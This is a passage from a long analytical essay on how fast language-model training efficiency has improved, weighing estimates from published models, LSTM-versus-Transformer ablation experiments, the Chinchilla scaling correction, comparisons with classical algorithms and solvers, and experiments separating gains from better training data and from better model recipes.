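Language model developers choose their own compute and data, and their choices may depend on how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could bias the estimate by Ho and colleagues, whose formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms.

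The best-resourced developers may well also have the best algorithms. If so, models with more data do better partly because of their algorithms, but the whole difference is counted as an effect of data in the fit. The estimate of β is then too high, and since the rate of progress is β_year/β, the estimated rate is too low.

Conversely, a developer with better algorithms may be able to release a leading model without using much data, while a competitor with worse algorithms has to make up for them with scale. The fit then underestimates how much data helps and overestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill considers both cases plausible and doesn't know which is more common.

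To derive the direction of the bias, Whitfill simplifies the scaling law by dropping the loss floor and the parameter term:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε.

ε measures how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of the average for that year. Ho and colleagues had no data on ε, so they left it out of their fit. Under mild conditions, the bias in β_year/β has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and ε.

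Whitfill then simulated the effect, using the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues and setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill also makes a first guess at the size of the bias. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If 0.37 is right and nothing else changes, they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Compute requirements would then fall by about 12% a year instead of the reported two-thirds, and would take more than five years to halve.

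Wait, though: selection alone can't explain a gap that large.

Selection strong enough to cut β from 0.37 to 0.04 would also inflate β_year, because datasets grew over time. If datasets doubled in size every year and algorithms didn't improve, the fit would show effective data growing about 300-fold a year, by Whitfill's formula. Ho and colleagues found growth of about 3.5-fold a year.

Most of the difference in β must therefore have some other cause. Ho and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes in that range. Experiments also disagree with each other. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.048, almost the same as the 0.05 that the fit implies.

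This makes a ninefold error less likely, but it doesn't show that the estimate is unbiased. Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate from published models, and the most reliable remedy is an experiment in which the researcher sets how much compute each algorithm gets.

### From 1.1× to 300× a year

Anson Ho reviewed the available estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Epoch AI published in February 2026. Ho accepted that Whitfill's objection could be devastating for the 2024 paper. Ho also reported that Whitfill had found a bug in the paper's code, but that it didn't change the numbers much.

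Some of the studies in the review fit a formula, as Ho and colleagues did. These include a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and the main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates capability from results on many benchmarks. Other studies pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this for a series of levels on a public index of model capability. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

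| Study | Method | Central estimate, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | formula | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | formula | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | formula | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | simpler regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
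| MIRI | lines at fixed capability levels | 20× | 2× to 200× |

Ho summarises the spread as around 1.1× to 300× a year, although one row of the review's table goes up to 400×. How a study averages its results can matter as much as the data. In MIRI's analysis, a weighted mean of the lines gives about 60× a year and the median gives 16×, while the overall guess is 20×.

Fitting a trend to only a few models can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. The Dota figure has the same weakness, since it also derives a rate from one comparison over a very short period.

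Ho still thinks that software progress of several times a year is likely, because different methods all suggest that such rates are possible. The review, for example, compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later model trained with the same amount of compute that scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Converting the difference in scores into compute gives a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

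Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. This covers all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason through problems, whereas the 2024 estimate of 3× covered only the main training on text. Ho adds that the guess might change from day to day.

Agreement between the central estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The third is another residual, calculated by subtracting the fall in hardware prices from the fall in AI model prices, and it measures the cost of using models rather than training them.

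### Too uncertain to confirm or break the pattern

A gain of 1.1× a year corresponds to a halving time of about seven years, and a gain of 300× a year to about six weeks. The solver estimates run from 13 months for Bixby's chain to 76 months for linear programming since 2001, so they all fall within this range. But the range is too wide to confirm that language models follow the classical pattern, because it is also consistent with much slower or much faster progress.

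Ho's narrower range of 2× to 50× a year corresponds to halving times of two to twelve months, shorter than any of the solver estimates. If it is right, efficiency in language models has improved faster than the classical record suggests. But the figure includes better data and any gains from scaling up, which the solver tests exclude, so it wouldn't show that algorithms improved faster.

The two versions of the 2024 paper report similar numbers but compare them differently with other fields. The preprint describes progress in language models as comparable to other areas of computing, perhaps towards the faster end, while the published version calls it much faster than in many other domains. The data are compatible with either description because the interval runs from 2 to 22 months.

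These estimates provide even less evidence about whether progress was steady, because the formula assumes a constant exponential rate and so produces a smooth curve whatever the data. Ho and colleagues tested for a one-time change in the rate. Progress looked much faster from 2017, when the Transformer appeared, but the difference mostly disappeared when they moved the dividing line to other years, and they had too little data to detect a modest change. Measuring how much of the gain came from a few inventions requires retraining old and new designs on the same text, much as solver researchers rerun old code.

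## From LSTM to Transformer: gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues compared old and new language models roughly as Bixby compared old and new solvers. They rebuilt older designs, trained old and new ones on the same web text, and measured the compute each needed to reach the same loss. They first published results in November 2025. A later revision changed many of the numbers and cut the estimated gain between 2012 and 2023 from 6,930× to 3,360×. Both totals are extrapolations, and the gains measured in the experiments were far smaller.

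### Old parts in a new model

The oldest design in the comparison is the LSTM (long short-term memory), the usual network for text before 2017. It reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. To continue "The keys that she left in the kitchen" with "are" instead of "is", it must still have "keys" in that memory. A Transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available and calculates a weight for each one at every prediction, so it can use "keys" directly, however many words lie in between.

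Transformers have also changed since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of these changes with ablation experiments. They reverted one part of a modern Transformer to an older version and checked how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant reached. The model had only 3.6 million parameters.

| Change | Gain from this change alone |
|---|---|
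| Newer activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer) | 1.17× |
| Newer way of encoding the position of each token | 1.44× |
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the training algorithm | 1.67× |

These gains are smaller than those developers usually report for their own inventions. Gundlach and colleagues found the same gap in the literature, where papers that introduce a technique report larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others.

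Multiplying the separate gains still overstates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, to get something like the Transformer of 2017, the product of the separate gains predicted a difference of 3.55×, but they measured 1.33×. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the old engine doesn't suit the new parts around it. Swapping one part at a time counts the whole effect of this mismatch against the old part.

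The LSTM in the comparison is a generic design available in 2012. A gain of 7.9× by 2023 is three doublings in eleven years, or one every 44 months, which is very close to the 42 months that Koch and colleagues' results imply for integer programming. Gundlach and colleagues also allow a factor of two, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Including it shortens the doubling time to 33 months. Progress since 2012 was probably somewhat faster than this, because the comparison leaves out improvements in data and in how text is split into tokens, and because the LSTM was trained with some methods developed after 2012. But it was still far slower than the doubling every eight months or so that Ho and colleagues had estimated from published models.

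### Two straight lines with different slopes

To find out what happens with more compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of models of each type, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the Transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. At each level of compute they took the best loss that any model of that type had reached, subtracted a loss floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the remainder:

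LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style Transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Modern Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093).

On logarithmic axes, each model's remaining loss falls in a straight line as compute increases. Ten times as much compute removes about 14% of the remaining loss for the LSTM and 19% for the modern Transformer.

The size of the gain follows from the two fits. Write the old method's reducible loss as aC^(−α) and the new method's as bC^(−β). Suppose the old method uses compute C, and let C′ be the compute with which the new method reaches the same loss:

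b(C′)^(−β) = aC^(−α)

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β).

The gain is the ratio of the two budgets:

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

The gain therefore grows with C if β is larger than α, and shrinks if β is smaller. For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, 1 − α/β is about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's budget grows tenfold.

The same equation can give the gain in terms of the Transformer's budget, as (a/b)^(1/α) · (C′)^(β/α − 1), where the exponent on C′ is about 0.39. The two versions give the same gain for any particular pair of models, but very different gains for the same budget, as the rounded fits show.

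| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if this is the LSTM's budget | Gain if this is the Transformer's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7× | 15× |
| 10¹⁹ | 49× | 220× |
| 10²² | 340× | 3,200× |

The left column shows how much compute someone planning to train an LSTM would save by training a Transformer instead, and the right column shows how much more compute an LSTM would need to match an existing Transformer. Notable models of 2023 used around 10²² FLOP on the trend that Gundlach and colleagues follow. Their total of 3,360× includes a factor of two for mixture-of-experts, which leaves about 1,700× for everything else. Allowing for rounding in the exponents, this is compatible with the right column but not the left. The saving from switching to a Transformer on a fixed budget of 10²² FLOP is several times smaller.

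### The Chinchilla correction

The other change that matters more at larger scale is a correction to how developers divided their compute. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so developers can use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the size of the model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to demonstrate it. Later work traced Kaplan's error to using small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and keeping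 the warm-up period the same length for every model.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of the correction without training anything. They took the loss formula that Hoffmann's team had fitted,

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

and assumed that it was true. For each budget they worked out the loss under Kaplan's division, then the compute that the best division would need to reach the same loss. Their closed-form solution gives these gains:

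| Budget (FLOP) | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²² | 3.4× |
| 10²³ | 7.3× |

So the gain falls at first and then rises. Around 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules recommend nearly the same thing, so following the wrong one wasted almost no compute. The waste became large only as developers kept following it with much larger budgets.

Developers made the correction by changing two settings of a program they already had, without a new architecture or training algorithm. Solvers can also improve when somebody finds better settings for them. The change cut the compute needed for a given loss, whether or not it counts as an algorithm.

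Gundlach and colleagues combine these gains into a total of 3,360× over eleven years at the 2023 training budget. Moving from an LSTM to a 2017-style Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule contributes 352×, the Chinchilla correction 3.7×, and everything else about 2.6×, most of it from mixture-of-experts. Counted in doublings, the first two make up 88% of the total. The total is equivalent to one doubling every 11 months, compared with 44 months for the gain measured at small scale. Most of the difference comes from growth in training budgets, which increased the gains from existing inventions.

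### One series of models, two growth rates

Suppose a developer trains a modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts every year without changing the method, and spends 4.2 times as much compute each time, the historical growth rate for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues find that the developer's algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. If the baseline is instead a dense Transformer, which uses all of its parameters for every token, the gain is a constant 2×, so efficiency doesn't grow from year to year.

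Both answers are correct. As scale increases, an LSTM would need an ever larger multiple of the Transformer's compute to keep up, but a developer who already uses Transformers can't gain anything more from that switch. Gundlach and colleagues write that even if we were certain to measure exponential progress against a fixed old method, that wouldn't guarantee any progress relative to current models.

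The zero depends on their assumption that mixture-of-experts gives 2× at every scale, which may well be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ widely. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. A reader's comment under MIT FutureTech's post *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* cites another study that found gains of about 3× when one expert in eight is active and 6× when one in 32 is. The comment adds that comparisons often understate the gain because such models need more text per active parameter than dense ones. If these results hold, the developer in the example would see some growth against dense Transformers too, though the rate would still depend on the choice of reference algorithm.

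Forethought also used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to calculate the gain if compute budgets never grew. From 2017 to 2025, the total gain was 21,400× with compute growing as it did historically, but 155× with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time from about seven months to about 13. Almost all of the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP comes from the single switch to Transformers.

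### Sorting lists of different lengths

Classical algorithms can also have gains that grow with scale. A familiar example is replacing an n² sort with an n log n sort, where the gain grows as n / log₂ n. In terms of the old method's computation, C = n², this gain is √C / log₂ √C, which grows almost as fast as C^0.5. The gain from LSTM to Transformer, the main improvement in language modelling, grows as C^0.28, so by this measure it depends less strongly on scale.

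Sorting has the same problem with reference algorithms. Suppose a company has a list of a million names that doubles in length every year, and it has always used an n log n sort. In the first year, the sort's advantage over an n² sort rises from 50,000× to about 95,000×, which looks like 90% efficiency growth, but there is no growth relative to last year's program.

A real case in Sherry and Thompson's data is the maximum subarray problem, which involves finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. In 1977 the obvious solution took on the order of n³ steps. By 1982 researchers had reduced this to n, and nobody has improved on that growth rate since. A program from 1982 is a million times faster than the first solution on a list of a thousand numbers, and a trillion times faster on a list of a million. Anyone who compared the two on each decade's typical datasets would therefore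 find rapid progress long after 1982, but only because the datasets had grown.

Across all their algorithm families, the measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the size of the input.

| Number of items | Improvement of the median family, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 6% | 12 years |
| A million | 15% | 5 years |
| A billion | 28% | 3 years |

The algorithms and the dates of discovery are the same in every row. At about a trillion items, the median family improved faster than hardware did. Sherry and Thompson ignored constant factors, such as whether a method takes n steps or 4n. When they reconstructed the number of steps for 65% of the families, including the constants made almost no difference. The best-known exceptions are some matrix multiplication methods, which in theory beat all others on large enough inputs but have such large constants that Sherry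 and Thompson know of no implementation.

Researchers run every solver release on the same instances, which mostly hides the effect of problem size. The effect is still visible when they split the results by difficulty, as in the CPLEX comparison, where the hardest models gained far more than the rest. If solver researchers had reported gains on the problems their largest customers had each year, they would probably have measured faster progress.

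Scale dependence therefore isn't a good reason to exclude machine learning from a reference class of classical algorithms, but it does mean that comparisons should hold the problem fixed. The solver results come from fixed instances, and the closest equivalent in language modelling is the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. At a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needs about eight times as much compute as a modern Transformer, and that ratio will stay the same however large frontier training runs become.

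Two differences remain. First, a company with a million names has to sort a million names, but the developer of a language model chooses the training budget, and a larger budget leads to a lower loss, so the target loss falls as scale grows. Second, the growth rates of sorting methods are proven for lists of any length, while the exponents 0.067 and 0.093 were measured on small models, and nobody has shown that they hold for large ones.

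### Extrapolating from small models

The statistical uncertainty in the exponents is tiny, at most ±0.001. The range of the data is a more serious problem. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho calls the extrapolation heroic. The LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues draw conclusions about budgets five orders of magnitude larger. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM itself. If a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP has a 1,700-fold advantage, an LSTM would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, more than a hundred million times the budget of the largest LSTM in the experiments.

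Over such distances, small differences in slope have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed only the exponents and left the rest of the formula alone, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The second test is too harsh because it also changes the predicted loss in the range where they have data. But even in the first test, the highest total is 74 times the lowest.

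They treat Transformer progress after 2017 as independent of scale because the exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, are similar. Taken literally, though, that small difference would double the gain between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

Other studies offer some support for a difference in slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol in which Transformer speech models also had a steeper exponent than LSTMs. They also cite work on translation that found little difference between Transformers and hybrids of the two designs as the amount of data grew. The Transformer's advantage is therefore reasonably likely to grow with compute, but its size at 10²² FLOP is uncertain by a factor of ten or so.

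The tuning of the LSTM is another weak point. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published on how to scale LSTMs. They started from settings that were among the best before Transformers took over, searched for a good learning rate at each size, and confirmed that two layers did worse than one. But one other setting shows how much could still be missing. The older recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. Removing dropout lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that improvement is worth

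((6.5 − 1.9) / (5.9 − 1.9))^(1/0.067) ≈ 8

times the compute. At this scale, a single setting was worth about as much as the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues found that setting, but they acknowledge that better ones may exist and could change the slopes. As a precedent, they cite plain gradient descent, which researchers long thought was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found only a small gap with very small batches and the right settings. If a better setting helped LSTMs of every size equally, it would reduce all the gains by the same factor, and they would still grow with scale. Only a setting that helped large LSTMs more would undermine the main result.

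Critics have also objected that the experiments cover too few inventions. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the experiments leave out, including the training algorithm Muon, which the commenter credits with a gain of about 2×. One of the researchers replied that the work aimed to explain progress up to the first half of 2023, and that many of these techniques came later. That is a fair answer for that period, but it means the low rate at small scale may not hold for the years since.

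It is also uncertain how much of the earlier 22,000× estimate these results explain. The first version of the figures came within a factor of about three of it, and the revised total falls short by 6.5×. The experiments left out data, tokenizers and longer contexts, which could fill the gap. But the two totals may not measure the same thing. Another commenter on the same post pointed out that each year after 2018 had many Transformers of different sizes, so if later ones were no better for the same compute, the statistical fit should in principle have shown no progress. But in practice, later models were also mostly larger. Ho, whose formula was used for the fit, now thinks that scale and better data were both important, and that most existing estimates were misleading because they didn't account for either. He adds that models improved over the year before his review without much growth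 in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

### Measuring against last year's methods

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers what this means for whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves ever faster without new chips. If growth in compute inflated the past rate of algorithmic progress, that rate is too high a forecast for a period when compute is fixed. Davidson accepts this but thinks the correction is small, because he expects AI companies to measure their progress every few months against their own recent methods rather than decade-old ones.

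He illustrates the point with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, using better methods. It calculates from the scaling curve of its 2025 methods that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, the company should instead use the 2026 methods to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, as in 2025. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×. Growth in compute therefore inflates the measured gain only from 2.5× to 3.3×.

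The formula shows why the error stays small. Suppose the new method's advantage over the old one grows with compute as quickly as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Tripling the budget before the measurement then raises the gain by a factor of 3^0.39, or about 1.5. The following year, the company compares its models with a reference that already includes the invention, so it adds nothing more to the measured progress. If the reference were fixed in 2012, the invention would keep adding to the measured progress every year.

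This is the same procedure as Bixby's chain of CPLEX releases. It avoids an outdated reference but leaves some other problems with chaining. A company that finds several scale-dependent improvements a year will overstate each one once, and the errors multiply in the total.

Davidson's conclusion also depends on his guess that the rumoured gains of ten times a year come from calculations like his first one. He asks companies to publish the second. His argument doesn't justify the public estimates that cover a decade. Chaining the results of Gundlach and colleagues as he recommends gives one large jump when Transformers replace LSTMs, a smaller gain from the Chinchilla correction, and little else before mid-2023 apart from mixture-of-experts. Frequent measurement would give a more accurate rate, but that rate would be low in most years for the architecture and training settings they tested.

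### Why algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates

Grace found that algorithms had roughly kept pace with hardware in several classical fields, and language models seemed to fit this pattern. The similarity has three broad explanations. People may have good ideas at a steady rate, in which case it is a coincidence. Ideas that would have been pointless on slower machines may become usable on faster ones. Or researchers may need computation to find the ideas, as the Overcoming Bias post suggests, or to test them at a large enough scale to see which ones work.

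Textbook algorithms mostly fit the first explanation. Getting from n³ to n on the maximum subarray problem didn't require a fast computer. Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known in the 1970s, and that the rate of improvement fell in later decades, while computers kept getting faster. If computing power had been the main constraint, the rate should have risen. Some of these algorithms had reached a proven limit, and the easier ideas may have run out.

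The evidence from solvers is more mixed. The largest jump in Bixby's data came from ideas published up to thirty years earlier, so lack of insight wasn't the obstacle. In SAT solving, faster hardware helped clause learning far more than the older backtracking method, as we would expect if better machines make some ideas more valuable.

For machine learning, the second and third explanations have more support. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on models too small to run short of memory, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models grew. Josephson's team reviewed the literature and ran tests on a model of 165 million parameters. Three techniques that work at any size gave a combined gain of about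 3.5×, while Josephson puts the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50× at large scale. He concludes that hardware and algorithms complement each other, and that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

The Chinchilla correction fits this well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that it came late partly because the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and partly because finding the mistake took a series of expensive runs. The Transformer fits less well, because Gundlach and colleagues found that it needed roughly an eighth of the LSTM's compute at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, so its advantage was visible in very small experiments. More compute greatly increased the Transformer's value but doesn't seem to have been necessary for discovering it.

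Forethought argues that the Transformer would still have become hard to miss as budgets grew. If nobody had thought of it before 2026, even a badly built version might then beat an LSTM by 100×, rather than the 1,000× of a well-built one, and researchers would notice. Davidson objects to the general claim that discoveries depend on scale, because algorithmic progress didn't slow down as the largest runs became too expensive for all but a few developers. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which is enough to reveal many improvements that depend on scale.

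The explanations lead to different forecasts of progress if compute stops growing. If ideas arrive independently of hardware, algorithms should keep improving at the rate measured with compute held constant. If hardware makes ideas usable or easier to find, progress should slow further as researchers exhaust what works at the current scale. Forethought adds that past progress could also lead us to underestimate future progress, because each new range of compute may open up its own set of improvements, and we can't infer much about how many there are from the number found in the previous range.

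## Better data against better model recipes

Gundlach and colleagues trained their old and new models on the same text, so their experiments don't measure gains from better training data. Developers have changed both the models and the data, and some researchers think the data contributed more.

### Three ways data can replace compute

A lot of web text teaches a model very little, so filtering out spam, broken pages and duplicates can let a model reach the same score with less text and therefore less compute. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a team at Apple compared web documents with sample questions from ten benchmarks and kept the 10% of the text that seemed to match them best. Models trained on that text needed 4.7× less compute to reach the average score of models trained on unfiltered text. The reduction was 10.4× on ARC-Easy, a set of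 school science questions, but only 1.8× on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, used a model with 7 billion parameters to rephrase web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. Models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. This range applies to large amounts of data and is partly extrapolated, since the longest runs used 200 billion tokens and the fitted curves extend to 8 trillion. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on synthetic textbooks was clearly worse.

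These speed-ups leave out the compute used for rewriting. A model uses roughly 2 FLOP per parameter to process a token and about 6 to train on one. The 7-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 28 billion FLOP per new token to read a page and write a version of similar length, while training a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 6 billion per token. With a third of the text rephrased, the rewriting takes about one and a half times as much compute as the training, and the speed-up falls from 5–10× to about 2–4×. The speed-up is larger if developers reuse the rephrased text for other models.

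The size of the gain also depends on which older dataset is the baseline. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from a data-curation company, reports that its synthetic data trained an 8-billion-parameter model up to 7.7 times faster than open web data, but only 2.7 times faster than an earlier synthetic dataset.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Ho's review for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. But training both models takes 103% of BERT's compute. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that distillation beats ordinary training only below a compute threshold that depends on the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Ho adds that distillation lets developers reach existing capabilities with less compute but doesn't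 give them access to higher ones.

Integer programming has no direct counterpart to better training data, because a solver's input is the problem itself. Tuning a solver to a library of test problems comes closest, but the solver still has to solve every instance in the library. OpenAI's ImageNet-only rule kept most gains from better data out of the AlexNet measurement, but estimates from published language models include them.

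### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (August 2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data, and that "better" mostly means closer to the tasks developers test their models on.

Millidge's main example compares two families of open models. Qwen3, from 2025, has practically the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2, from 2023, but does far better on benchmarks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, and Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't cover. He compares the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores across generations, and to raising a child solely to prepare for one exam. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge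 AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell.

The Qwen3 example doesn't hold compute fixed. Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so some of its advantage comes from extra training compute. Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence. He also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, through reinforcement learning and new optimizers.

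Comparing published models can't separate the effect of better data from that of better recipes, because the models usually differ in several ways at once. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on the benchmark HellaSwag with about a tenth of the compute. The comment presents this as a large gain that needed no synthetic data or distillation. The post's author replied that Gopher's training text included about 20 times as much material from books, which could explain the gap just as well as a better recipe.

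Millidge therefore proposed training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with compute fixed, to see whether the newer recipe or the newer data brought the larger improvement. He expected the newer data to help more.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026, two researchers ran a larger version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a much larger share of the web, and its developers filtered it with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

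The researchers trained models at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they looked for the best model size for the recipe and corpus. They used the same tokenizer and context length throughout and tuned the learning rate. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. To calculate a gain, they took the score of an older recipe or corpus at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer one reached it.

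| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× | 20 months |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 38 months |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 18 months |

They summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data than from models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Since efficiency gains compound, comparing doublings makes more sense. Data brought 3.6 doublings and recipes brought 1.9, so data contributed about twice as much.

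The recipe result is the most comparable to solver speed-ups because it excludes changes in the data. Its doubling time of 38 months is close to the 42 months for integer programming since 2001 and the 44 months implied by Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale experiments. By this measure, model recipes have improved about as fast as solvers, and language models look faster because their data has also improved. Even the combined rate for data and recipes, 1.57× a year, is well below the 3× that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models.

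Before this experiment, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* had offered a rough guess at why the training program nanochat matches GPT-2 for about 600 times less money, seven years later: 8× from data, 5× from better learning algorithms, 6× from cheaper hardware and 2.5× from running the hardware more efficiently. The data and algorithm figures are fairly close to the measured gains, though nobody had tested the breakdown.

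### The two gains overlap

The researchers conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus with about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then fitted a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus. The formula explained 88% of the variance in the scores.

If the savings in compute were also independent, they would multiply:

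12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44.

But the measured joint gain of 1.57× a year compounds over six years to

1.57⁶ ≈ 15.

Even 1.65× a year, the upper end of the researchers' one-standard-deviation range, gives only about 20×. The joint gain is therefore about a third of what it would be if the savings were independent.

Score gains can add up even when compute savings don't multiply. Suppose that at 10¹⁹ FLOP new data adds 5.4 points, a new recipe adds 2.8, and both together add 8.2, which is exactly the sum. If every model loses 5 points when its compute falls tenfold, the data saves about 12× in compute, the recipe about 3.6×, and both together about 44×, which is the product. But if the model with both improvements instead loses 7 points for each tenfold cut, it falls back to the old score after a cut of only about 15×.

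The 88% is also weaker evidence than it seems. The remaining 12% includes both random noise and any interaction between data and recipe, and the researchers couldn't separate the two because they did only one run per combination. An interaction could also be concentrated in the combinations that matter most for the total, such as the newest recipe on the newest corpus.

Because the gains overlap, the credit each upgrade gets depends on which comes first, as it did for hardware and software in SAT solving. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination of data and recipe, the 2025 recipe adds only 1.25× once a developer has the 2025 data, while the data adds about 4× once a developer has the recipe. Data then accounts for 92% of the total doublings if it is upgraded first and 52% if it is upgraded second. Gundlach and colleagues also found that several changes to a Transformer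 gave a smaller gain together than their separate gains implied.

### Limits of the experiment

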